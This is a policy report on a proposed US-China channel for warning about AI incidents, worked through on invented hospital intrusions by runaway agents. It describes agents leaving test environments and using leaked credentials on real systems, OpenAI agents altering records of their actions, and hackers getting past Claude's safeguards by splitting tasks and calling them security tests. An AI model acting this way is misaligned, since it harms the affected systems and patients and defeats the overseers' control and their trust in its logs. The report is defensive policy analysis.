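News of the breaches had come out piecemeal in November. CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026) reported that someone had apparently got into the National Crime Information Center, a database that police nationwide use for warrants and background checks. On 24 November, Volz, Pager and Barnes described an intrusion into a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public material such as satellite images and social media, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*. KSL carried a separate Associated Press account of the same breach, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*.

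| Claim | Who has made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders entered the FBI's crime database | Trump and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke about it in interviews | Publicly acknowledged |
| Intruders entered an intelligence system used by the CIA, but no classified material | Anonymous sources in two news organisations' reports | Well supported, though the CIA declined to comment |
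| The Agriculture Department took applications offline after a security incident | A department employee | Reported, without public confirmation |
| Hackers linked to China carried out all three intrusions with ARTEX | Anonymous officials and outside experts | Suspected |

By the evening of 4 December no agency had publicly named a culprit. It was also unclear whether the intruders had done more than probe for easy openings, as earlier Chinese hackers often had. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told the New York Times that Beijing opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes". He added that countries should work together to write new rules on AI and cybersecurity.

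American officials had given much more evidence for an accusation in August. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reported that the Justice Department traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA to a private Chinese company, which the FBI said had sold stolen information to China's intelligence services. The department seized three internet domains and relied on an FBI agent's affidavit, which anyone can read and dispute, according to CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. Beijing denied that accusation too. The hacking had begun in 2018, so a formal accusation can come years too late to help anyone decide how to respond.

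### A tool that anyone can use

ARTEX is open-source software for testing a network's defences. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the intrusion. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026, and its use was one of the early signs that made investigators suspect China, according to Dnews' account of a *New York Times* report.

That sign is weak by itself. Microsoft found Chinese groups, North Korean groups and criminals all using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The engineer withdrew it in October because of the abuse, but copies continued to spread. ARTEX has no model of its own and can run on American or Chinese ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported that the FBI found attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's,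 which are cheap and did not refuse requests presented as security tests. Criminals outside China would have the same reasons to choose those models as Chinese state hackers.

American officials may be keeping better evidence secret. The FBI has not publicly connected ARTEX to the breaches of government agencies, as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out. Microsoft has linked a Chinese state-aligned group to other attacks that used ARTEX, including one in October on the IT company ConnectWise, but that doesn't show who entered the FBI's database.

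In this report's terms, these intrusions were deliberate attacks or misuse, depending on who gave the instructions. Nobody has suggested that they were accidents. They still matter for loss of control, because an agent following instructions and one that has strayed from them now look more alike. ARTEX makes rapid, varied requests and does not hide them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that such tools "trade stealth for speed". In one case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's cloud storage.

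State hackers now use noisy tools themselves, so an investigator can no longer take this much noise as a sign that no professional spy was involved, as one might once have done. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a blog post by the security company Tenable, even groups deliberate AI attacks and agents that escaped containment in one list of seven incidents.

The number of victims is also a poor guide to intent. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that officials found it unusual for several breaches to succeed in different places at once. Automation makes such a cluster easy to produce. Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026) reports that the hackers in the ConnectWise campaign tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems and that most attempts failed. An AI agent outside human control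 could also try thousands of systems without anyone having chosen them.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

A year earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to run most of an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking steps and calling it routine security testing.

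Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People intervened only a handful of times in each attempt. Claude sometimes invented passwords. The hackers got into a few of their targets.

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

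Anthropic had a commercial and political interest in the story, but it was also admitting that spies had used its own product. The ARTEX attacks have since made its claim about automation easier to believe. They don't help confirm that a Chinese state group was responsible, so outsiders still have to trust Anthropic on that point. Beaumont's complaint applies equally to governments, because when others can't check any part of an account, they have to rely on the reputation of whoever gives it.

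### Chips, copied models and a business warning

The two governments were meanwhile quarrelling over technology and trade. Washington's rules of 16 November were meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which Washington considers a loophole, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Earlier American rules kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so they had been renting them in Southeast Asia to train their models. Beijing called the new restrictions "economic coercion", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

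China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Beijing could retaliate by reimposing controls on rare earths or by letting a suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States come back into force.

A dispute over chips makes an honest warning riskier to give, although it does not make any particular intrusion more likely to be an attack. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes from a rented data centre in Malaysia and gets into an American hospital's computers. To be believed, Beijing would have to say which servers the agent came from. American export officials could then see where the company was renting computing power, and perhaps work out which chips it was using. The company would therefore have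 a strong reason to hide the accident from Beijing, and Beijing would have a strong reason to hide it from Washington.

Accusations of copying have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a thinly sourced blog post, Bessent threatened sanctions in July after saying officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that handed over records of its agent's actions might worry that American officials would search them for signs of copying.

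American companies have the opposite worry, that Chinese hackers will steal their models outright. According to Gulf News, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews by RAND, a research organisation, had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had not had access to its systems. A company that fears theft will be reluctant to tell Beijing where an experimental model was running and which protections failed.

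On 30 November the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative's office warned American companies that they could face penalties in China for obeying American sanctions and export controls, and that their employees might have trouble leaving the country. The Chinese commerce ministry told Washington to "stop its malicious smearing" and said its rules targeted no particular country. The Trade Representative's office and the ministry are also involved in the AI talks, so some of the people who would have to make a warning credible are publicly accusing each other of bad faith.

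### "Our agent escaped"

If a company lost control of an AI agent, its government would say that the agent had escaped, but a government caught spying could say the same. The victim has to judge how much more likely a government would be to say this after an accident than after an attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters. Imagine 100 intrusions that look alike to the victim, which believes that 80 are attacks and 20 are accidents. Suppose the other government sends an early warning, with details that the victim can check, in 60 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks. The victim then receives 12 honest warnings and 4 false ones, so a warning lowers its estimate of the chance of an attack from 80 per cent to 25 per cent (4 in 16).

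| What the victim hears | Attacks | Accidents | Belief in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has been decided yet | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| An early warning with checkable details | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| A bare denial, made in half of all cases of either kind | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Silence, where warnings are customary | 76 | 8 | about 90% |

The denial may well be true, but it doesn't help the victim judge what happened, because the victim would hear it equally often after an accident or an attack. The value of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely it is after an accident than after an attack. In the example it is twelve times as likely, which turns odds of four to one in favour of an attack into odds of three to one against it.

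Silence is informative only once governments regularly send warnings. If they warned in 5 per cent of accidents and 1 per cent of attacks, silence would leave the victim's belief that it was attacked almost unchanged, at about 81 per cent. With the higher rates in the table, silence raises that belief to about 90 per cent. This gives governments a reason to warn, but one that doesn't yet know about an accident, as in the Medicare case, can't do so and will look guilty anyway.

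Even a good warning may not be enough if the victim is already suspicious. The same warning lowers a starting belief of 95 per cent only to 61 per cent. The breaches reported in November and December raise the starting belief of American officials. One who has just read that China was probably inside the FBI's database will start higher than one who has not, and Bessent, who blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks, may start higher still.

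Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," and added that he thought the Americans were better at it. If an OpenAI agent turned up in a Chinese ministry's network and Washington claimed innocence, Beijing could quote Trump's remark in response.

### What a liar would have to give up

A warning is informative if an attacker would lose something by sending it. It might include details the victim can check against its own logs, such as the addresses the agent used, the account it took over and the time it entered. But a match proves only that the sender knows about the intrusion, and a spy agency would know about its own operation too.

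The details help because the victim can use them to remove the intruder. An operator that has lost control of an agent wants the agent removed, whereas a spy usually wants to stay. In December 2025, American and Canadian agencies said that hackers linked to China had kept access to one victim from April 2024 until at least September 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say*. Those hackers would have lost some 17 months of access if they had started by giving the victim a truthful list of the servers and accounts involved.

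The protection is much weaker against a quick theft. If an agent finishes stealing within five minutes, its operator loses little by reporting the addresses an hour later and calling the theft an accident. In such cases false warnings could be far more common than 5 per cent. The victim should also give less credit to a message that arrives after the victim has found the intruder, since the sender is then giving up access it was about to lose anyway. China's explanation of its balloon in 2023 had this weakness, because it came after the United States had found the balloon.

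An attacker could also report one agent to keep another hidden. The victim would therefore need to keep searching after the reported agent was gone, and an honest sender would have no reason to object.

In response to the accusation of December 2025, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said that China did not "encourage, support or connive at cyber attacks". Beijing could say that about any intrusion, and it has rejected American accusations in similar terms many times, so the denial carries little information. Liu also complained that the Americans had neither made a request about the matter nor presented evidence. That is a fairer point, because a government that has received no addresses or times cannot give a specific answer, even if it wants to.

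### Reasons to keep quiet

Many officials would advise against sending any warning. A warning would show a rival that a company had failed to contain its agent, and possibly how. It could also reveal an unpatched software flaw that the agent had used. The sender can limit what it reveals by reporting what the agent touched in the victim's network and leaving out how the model works. Much of that evidence is already in the victim's logs. Concealing the flaw would be harder to justify, since the victim may need to know about it to keep the agent out.

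A warning also invites blame. OpenAI's notice to Australia led to a parliamentary hearing. A Chinese company could expect sanctions or an indictment, and an American one could lose its business in China. Neither government can guarantee that nothing will follow, because courts and legislators may act on their own. They could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault, as Washington and Moscow in effect did for nuclear accidents in 1971. Such an agreement would help most when a government has something embarrassing to disclose, which is also when the other side most needs the warning.

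Once spies know what a credible warning looks like, they can also prepare a false one in advance as a cover story. In the example, if attackers sent false warnings in 15 per cent of cases instead of 5, a victim who received a warning would think attack and accident equally likely. At 60 per cent, the warning would be as useless as the denial.

A government caught sending a false warning would find its later ones disbelieved, even if they were true and urgent. That risk should discourage a government from lying about an ordinary theft of files. It might still take the risk once, to delay the American response while it disabled ports or power stations at the start of a war over Taiwan. A warning should therefore carry less weight in such a crisis, although that is also when mistaking an accident for an attack would be most dangerous. The victim would then have to rely more on its own defences,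 such as cutting the affected connections regardless of who was responsible.

These objections are good reasons not to take a warning at face value. A government that has had a real accident may still do better to warn its rival than to say nothing, since the rival already suspects an attack and may find the agent anyway.

### What the breaches changed in the talks

Accusations of spying have not stopped the talks so far. The Justice Department made its case against the Chinese company on 26 August. Within a month, the two governments held their AI exchange in New York and agreed to create the incident channel. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a Chinese state-aligned group in October, and the FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen six days later and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The FBI and CIA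 breaches became public only after that meeting, so they cannot explain why the meeting produced so little on the incident channel.

Neither government has said it is suspending or delaying the AI Dialogue because of the breaches. The administration has played them down. Trump said of recent disruptions, "It's life", and Clayton told ABC that the FBI was handling its incident "in the ordinary course". The administration has also left the accusation to anonymous officials, and so has avoided having to demand an apology or impose a penalty before the presidents meet again.

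Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the breaches as "a call to action". He wants to rebuild the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has lost staff and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. CISA is one of the few American agencies that could quickly compare a Chinese warning with the logs of a hospital or a federal department. On 30 November it said it had already responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX, but gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Its reduced staff would have to assess a warning about a real accident while also handling such incidents.

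An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the Democrats were likely to push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January, when the trade truce is due to expire. Trump and Xi are expected to meet in Miami before then, for the first time since the FBI and CIA breaches became public.

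## What a minimal channel would need, worked through on one incident

The following incident is invented. An American laboratory is testing an agent that is supposed to book appointments on a practice copy of a clinic's website. The practice site fails to load, so the agent looks for a real one and finds the scheduling system of a hospital in Chengdu. It gets in with a password that a contractor left in public code. It moves about 400 appointments, some of them for operations, and leaves a small script that rearranges the calendar every hour.

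A milder episode that Anthropic disclosed in October began in much the same way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

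| Hours since entry | Washington | Beijing | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tuesday 10:00 | Tuesday 23:00 | The agent enters the hospital's scheduling system |
| 2 | 12:00 | Wednesday 01:00 | Monitoring software at the laboratory flags connections to an unfamiliar address in China |
| 3 | 13:00 | 02:00 | An engineer stops the agent and saves its records |
| 5 | 15:00 | 04:00 | The laboratory identifies the hospital, finds out about the script and calls the American government |
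| 6 | 16:00 | 05:00 | American officials decide to notify Beijing |
| 7 | 17:00 | 06:00 | They send the first message, and a Chinese duty officer acknowledges it within 15 minutes |
| 8 | 18:00 | 07:00 | The hospital's technicians delete the script and change the password |
| 9 | 19:00 | 08:00 | The clinic opens and staff work from the previous day's backup |
| 13 | 23:00 | 12:00 | The Americans send a second message |

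This is close to a best case, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. The laboratory can stop its own agent at hour 3, but only the hospital can delete the script, so a warning is still useful after the laboratory thinks it has the problem under control.

### Hours 0 to 5: the report at home

Triolo's advice to start with domestic reporting rules matters most at hour 5, when the laboratory in the example calls Washington. The call is voluntary, because even the two state laws that come closest to requiring a report would not require one here.

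The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Two other clauses could apply to a runaway agent. One covers catastrophic harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agent in Chengdu neither hurt nor deceived anyone. OpenAI's agents did alter records of their actions during the Hugging Face attack, which took place during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the deception clause would apply to them.

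The final version of New York's RAISE Act, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires each large developer to name three people officials can contact, which would help if they had urgent questions about Chengdu.

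By contrast, China's measures on reporting network security incidents apply to operators of networks in China, so the duty to report would fall on the hospital. The Cyberspace Administration's Q&A on the measures, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. An English summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists human factors, cyberattacks, and software defects or failures among the possible causes. An intrusion by a runaway agent fits this definition without anyone having to establish whether it was an accident.

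| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, incident reporting measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 November 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Operators of networks in China |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
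| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Runaway agent that injures nobody | Covered only if the harm is catastrophic or the deception clause applies | The same | Covered if it harms a network and has wider negative effects |

The Chinese deadlines in the table come from ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) gives a one-hour deadline for all operators, but describes the duty as applying to serious incidents. A hospital might therefore not have to report a few misplaced appointments, but it would have a harder time arguing that 400 were not serious.

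The difference in deadlines could cause suspicion. If the night staff in Chengdu noticed the changes at midnight, Beijing could know about the intrusion by 04:00, when the laboratory is only just calling Washington. If a patient then missed an urgent operation and died, the laboratory would have to report under California's law, but in some circumstances it could take 15 days to do so. A Chinese official used to deadlines of one and four hours might take such a long silence for concealment.

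Even a prompt report to a U.S. state might not reach anyone who could call Beijing. California's officials may pass reports to the federal government but do not have to, and they must first strongly consider trade secrets and national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's officials have similar discretion.

The federal government has begun to fill this gap. In October, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. The next day, according to Hoefer, three agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents, but it is voluntary.

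One of several bills before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, yet it began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Chengdu case would fall outside the bill for the same reasons. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic has circulated that would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent serious risk.

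Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would both override some state laws on incident reporting. This would make little difference here, because those laws do not cover the Chengdu case. To cover it, a rule would need to require companies to call a federal office within a few hours of discovering that their agent had entered a foreign system without permission, even if this happened during testing and no one was hurt.

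Companies also need a reason to comply. New York can fine a developer up to a million dollars for a first failure to report. In China, according to the law firm Linklaters, regulators may reduce or waive the liability of an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A similar rule in America might make a laboratory's lawyers less inclined to delay a report.

### Hour 6: the decision to notify

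At hour 6, American officials know that an agent got into a hospital's computer systems and moved appointments, but they don't know whether anyone will miss an operation. The notification threshold determines whether they must warn Beijing.

| Possible threshold | Would it require a warning at hour 6? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Not yet |
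| Entry into a protected sector, such as healthcare (adapted from Jiang) | Yes |
| Death or bodily injury (the main test in California and New York) | No |

Under Chan's threshold, the Americans could wait to send a warning until the clinic opened and doctors started cancelling operations. In the timeline, they send it two hours earlier, when it could still prevent the cancellations. Triolo's threshold would get the warning out in time, but it would also apply to an agent that got into the booking page of a restaurant in China.

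A proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests a compromise between the two. In September, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that Jiang wanted protections around critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He proposed limits on what AI systems may attack, but his list of sectors could also be used to decide when to warn. Each government would warn the other when an agent entered a system in a listed sector without permission, or caused serious harm anywhere else. The two sides would have to agree only on the list, and an official could decide whether to warn about Chengdu without estimating the damage.

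Sisson's distinction between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks is more useful for deciding who should handle the case. The Chengdu intrusion belongs in her first group, and since it does not affect nuclear command or similarly critical systems, technical staff could deal with it without involving either president. However, only the American side has the records showing that it was an accident.

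Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash would count as an incident. The first two could be crimes or espionage, which police and intelligence services already handle. A minimal channel could exclude all three unless an agent was acting without its operator's permission.

An official on duty must also be allowed to send the message. If the text needs approval from the Treasury, the Pentagon and the White House, one hour will not be enough. The agencies could approve a standard form in advance, so that at hour 6 the duty official would only have to confirm the facts and check that the case met the threshold.

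### Hour 7: the first message

Answers to five questions would tell the hospital what it needs to block and Beijing what it is dealing with.

| Question | Draft answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Is it still running? | The company stopped the agent at 02:00 Beijing time. A script it left on the hospital's server is probably still running. |
| Which systems did it reach? | The hospital's scheduling system, where it moved about 400 appointments. We have found no sign that it opened medical records, but have not ruled this out. |
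| How can you recognise and block it? | It used the attached network addresses and account. Delete the attached script, change the account's password and restore appointments from a backup made before 23:00 on Tuesday. |
| Was a human directing it? | A company was testing the agent. According to its records, nobody told the agent to enter the hospital's system. We are still checking this. |
| When is the next update? | By 12:00 Beijing time today, even if we have nothing new. |

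The form would also need a reference number, the sender's name and telephone number, and a standard sentence that a notice is not an admission of fault, on the model of the 1971 nuclear agreement. The governments should agree on Chinese and English versions of the fixed text beforehand, so that an interpreter at six in the morning does not have to choose between the two meanings of *shikong*.

A victim will doubt the fourth answer most. LaRoche, who according to The Straits Times called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised the same problem. No sentence in a first message can solve it. The third answer is better evidence, because a spy would rarely help the victim remove the intruder.

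A report to California must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. None of that would help a hospital technician find the script, so a company that prepared only that report would not have a useful warning ready.

The first message should leave out:

- the model's design, abilities and training, which would help a competitor and would not help the hospital
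- how the agent got out of its test, unless the same weakness is putting the hospital at risk
- the agent's full records, which could reveal other tests
- patients' names and medical details
- guesses about the cause, and any apology or accusation
- requests for something in return, such as access to the hospital's logs

Whether to name the company is a harder choice, but the Americans would probably do better to name it. Leaving the name out would protect the company for a few hours, but Chinese investigators may recognise the network addresses anyway, and the Americans would then seem to be hiding more. Triolo told VOA that how long a channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, so they would also need a rule that neither may publish a first message without asking the other.

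### From the acknowledgement to the follow-up

In the acknowledgement, a Chinese duty officer should say only that the message has arrived, who is handling it and when that person will reply. The officer could send it without accepting the American account, and so without waiting for the leadership to settle on a position. If no acknowledgement came within 15 minutes, the Americans would try a second number and then the embassy.

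Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In China, CNCERT/CC seems the best candidate because it already handles computer emergencies. In the United States, CAISI has expertise in AI models and CISA in intrusions. Which agency answers matters less than having staff on duty all night who can reach the other agency.

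Jiang has also proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, because automated exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. That would be the right line if the agent had entered an air-defence network. For a hospital intrusion, it could make matters worse, because a call from the Pentagon might sound like a warning of something larger. The same problem could arise if the process Michael is designing ends with a Pentagon office making the call.

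At 07:00 the hospital's technicians remove the script. They should do this even if they think the American story is a lie, because the script does the same damage either way. Chinese officials can decide what they believe later, when they may also have a report from the hospital and could compare its times and addresses with the American ones.

The second message, at noon in Beijing, would correct any errors in the first. If the laboratory had found that the agent did open medical records, Washington would have to say so then, and its readiness to report bad news would make its other statements more credible. Within about a month, the Americans would send a written account of the cause and of what the laboratory had changed. The Chinese would confirm what they had found in the hospital and whether any patient had been harmed.

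### The same accident with a Chinese open-weight model

Suppose somebody downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it as an agent on a rented server in the Netherlands. The agent gets into an Ohio hospital's scheduling system and moves 400 appointments. Nobody knows who the user is.

| Step | American laboratory's agent in Chengdu | Unknown user's agent in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The laboratory notices after two hours | The hospital notices when patients arrive at the wrong time |
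| Report at home | The laboratory calls Washington | The hospital can report the damage, but nobody reports what the agent was told to do |
| Decision to notify | Washington decides | Beijing knows nothing |
| First message | Answers all five questions | Washington can describe the damage and the traces in the hospital's logs |
| Acknowledgement | Possible | Possible |
| Containment | The laboratory stops the agent and the hospital deletes the script | The hospital can block the agent, which may continue elsewhere until the server company cuts it off |
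| Follow-up | The laboratory's records explain the cause | The cause may never be known |

The domestic reporting laws would not help. The Chinese measures apply to operators of networks in China, but the damaged network is in Ohio, and the model's developer has had no incident on its own network. Even if a Chinese laboratory had been running the agent itself, the regulator's published definition would not clearly cover harm to a hospital abroad. This gap is about as serious as the one in the American state laws.

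Sisson's two categories also can't be applied here, because nobody can tell whether the user lost control of the agent or deliberately directed it at the hospital. American investigators might identify the model before they learned anything about the user, and even a truthful denial from Beijing would not help them.

The channel would therefore need a second form, for sightings, which either government could send about an agent of unknown origin. Washington would state what the agent had done in Ohio, attach its addresses and typical commands, and say the report was not an accusation. Beijing could check whether Chinese hospitals had seen the same traces and ask the developer whether it recognised the behaviour. The two governments would also have to contact the Dutch authorities, who could order the server company to act.

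If the unknown user had chosen Meta's open-weight Llama and the victim were in Chengdu, the US government would know just as little.

### Additions in order of the trust they need

The five questions and a staffed desk at each end are the minimum. The two governments could add to them, but each addition would require more trust because it would reveal more or give the other side more opportunity to cheat.

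| Addition | What each side has to reveal or give up |
|---|---|
| Test calls | Who answers, and how quickly |
| Quarterly meetings | A selection of past incidents |
| Joint drills | Who makes decisions, and how long they take |
| Exchange of testing methods | What each side can detect in its own models |
| Agreed limits | Some freedom to develop or use AI |

A weekly test call would cost almost nothing. An officer in Washington would send a dummy form, and one in Beijing would return it with a time stamp. If the replies stopped, both sides would learn about the problem before an emergency.

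Quarterly meetings would help the staff get to know each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts in government agencies stay in regular contact and share information without bargaining over it. That would avoid another dispute over export controls like the one in Geneva.

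At a Brookings discussion on 6 October, Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would not first have to negotiate exactly what each must disclose. The speakers the newspaper quotes on this all work at American institutions, so their agreement does not show that Beijing would accept the idea. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would suit a first meeting because OpenAI and the Australian government have already published a lot about them. China could contribute the ROME case, which its researchers described in a paper.

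In a timed joint drill, officials could work through the Chengdu incident and find out, for instance, whether anyone at CNCERT/CC could reach a hospital at six in the morning. Each government would also show a rival how slowly its own agencies cooperate, which is why drills come after meetings. Participants in the 2015 cybercrime dialogue were discussing hypothetical incidents within about a year, so a joint drill is a realistic prospect.

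Testing methods are more sensitive, because a government that shared its best tests would also reveal what those tests fail to catch. Sheehan told the October discussion that experts could compare ways to assess loss of control and to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. He also asked how engineers can build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that a model can't escape. A better sandbox would have prevented the accident in Chengdu. The Carnegie Endowment wants the two governments to start with testing because the methods in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised. Bessent also listed testing among his expectations for November. They have a point if the governments share only published methods, which would require less trust than a drill.

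Agreed limits need the most trust, because neither government could easily check whether the other was complying. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines around nuclear systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

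### Whether to ask for more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept restraints. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

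McGuire would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports his argument that a larger lead would give the United States room to write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic makes a related argument, that companies in both countries will rush their releases if Chinese models catch up. McGuire may be right about what Beijing will accept, but tighter controls could make even a minimal channel harder to maintain, because a Chinese company that fears losing its chips has more reason to hide an accident.

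The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted the September talks to go further. It recommended that the two sides share their fears about loss of control and begin to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought that recent incidents with rogue agents had created an opening that Washington would be foolish not to test. That opening looks small after Trump's remarks about brakes that month, although discussing the speed of development would not commit either government to slowing down.

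The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) made a more specific proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November. He called the September agreement a good first step but observed that incident notification works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

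The Chengdu case partly supports him. By the time Washington sent its message, the agent had been out of the hospital for four hours and the appointments were already wrong. But the laboratory was still testing the agent, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. Any such rules would have to cover how companies run their tests.

The Ohio case supports Abiri more strongly. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, the channel can do little except pass on sightings. Testing before release was the last chance to find that the model tended to break into systems when its normal methods failed. Each government would have to trust the other's regulators to enforce a duty to test on companies they also want to see win. For now, that makes Abiri's proposal harder to achieve than anything in the table except agreed limits.
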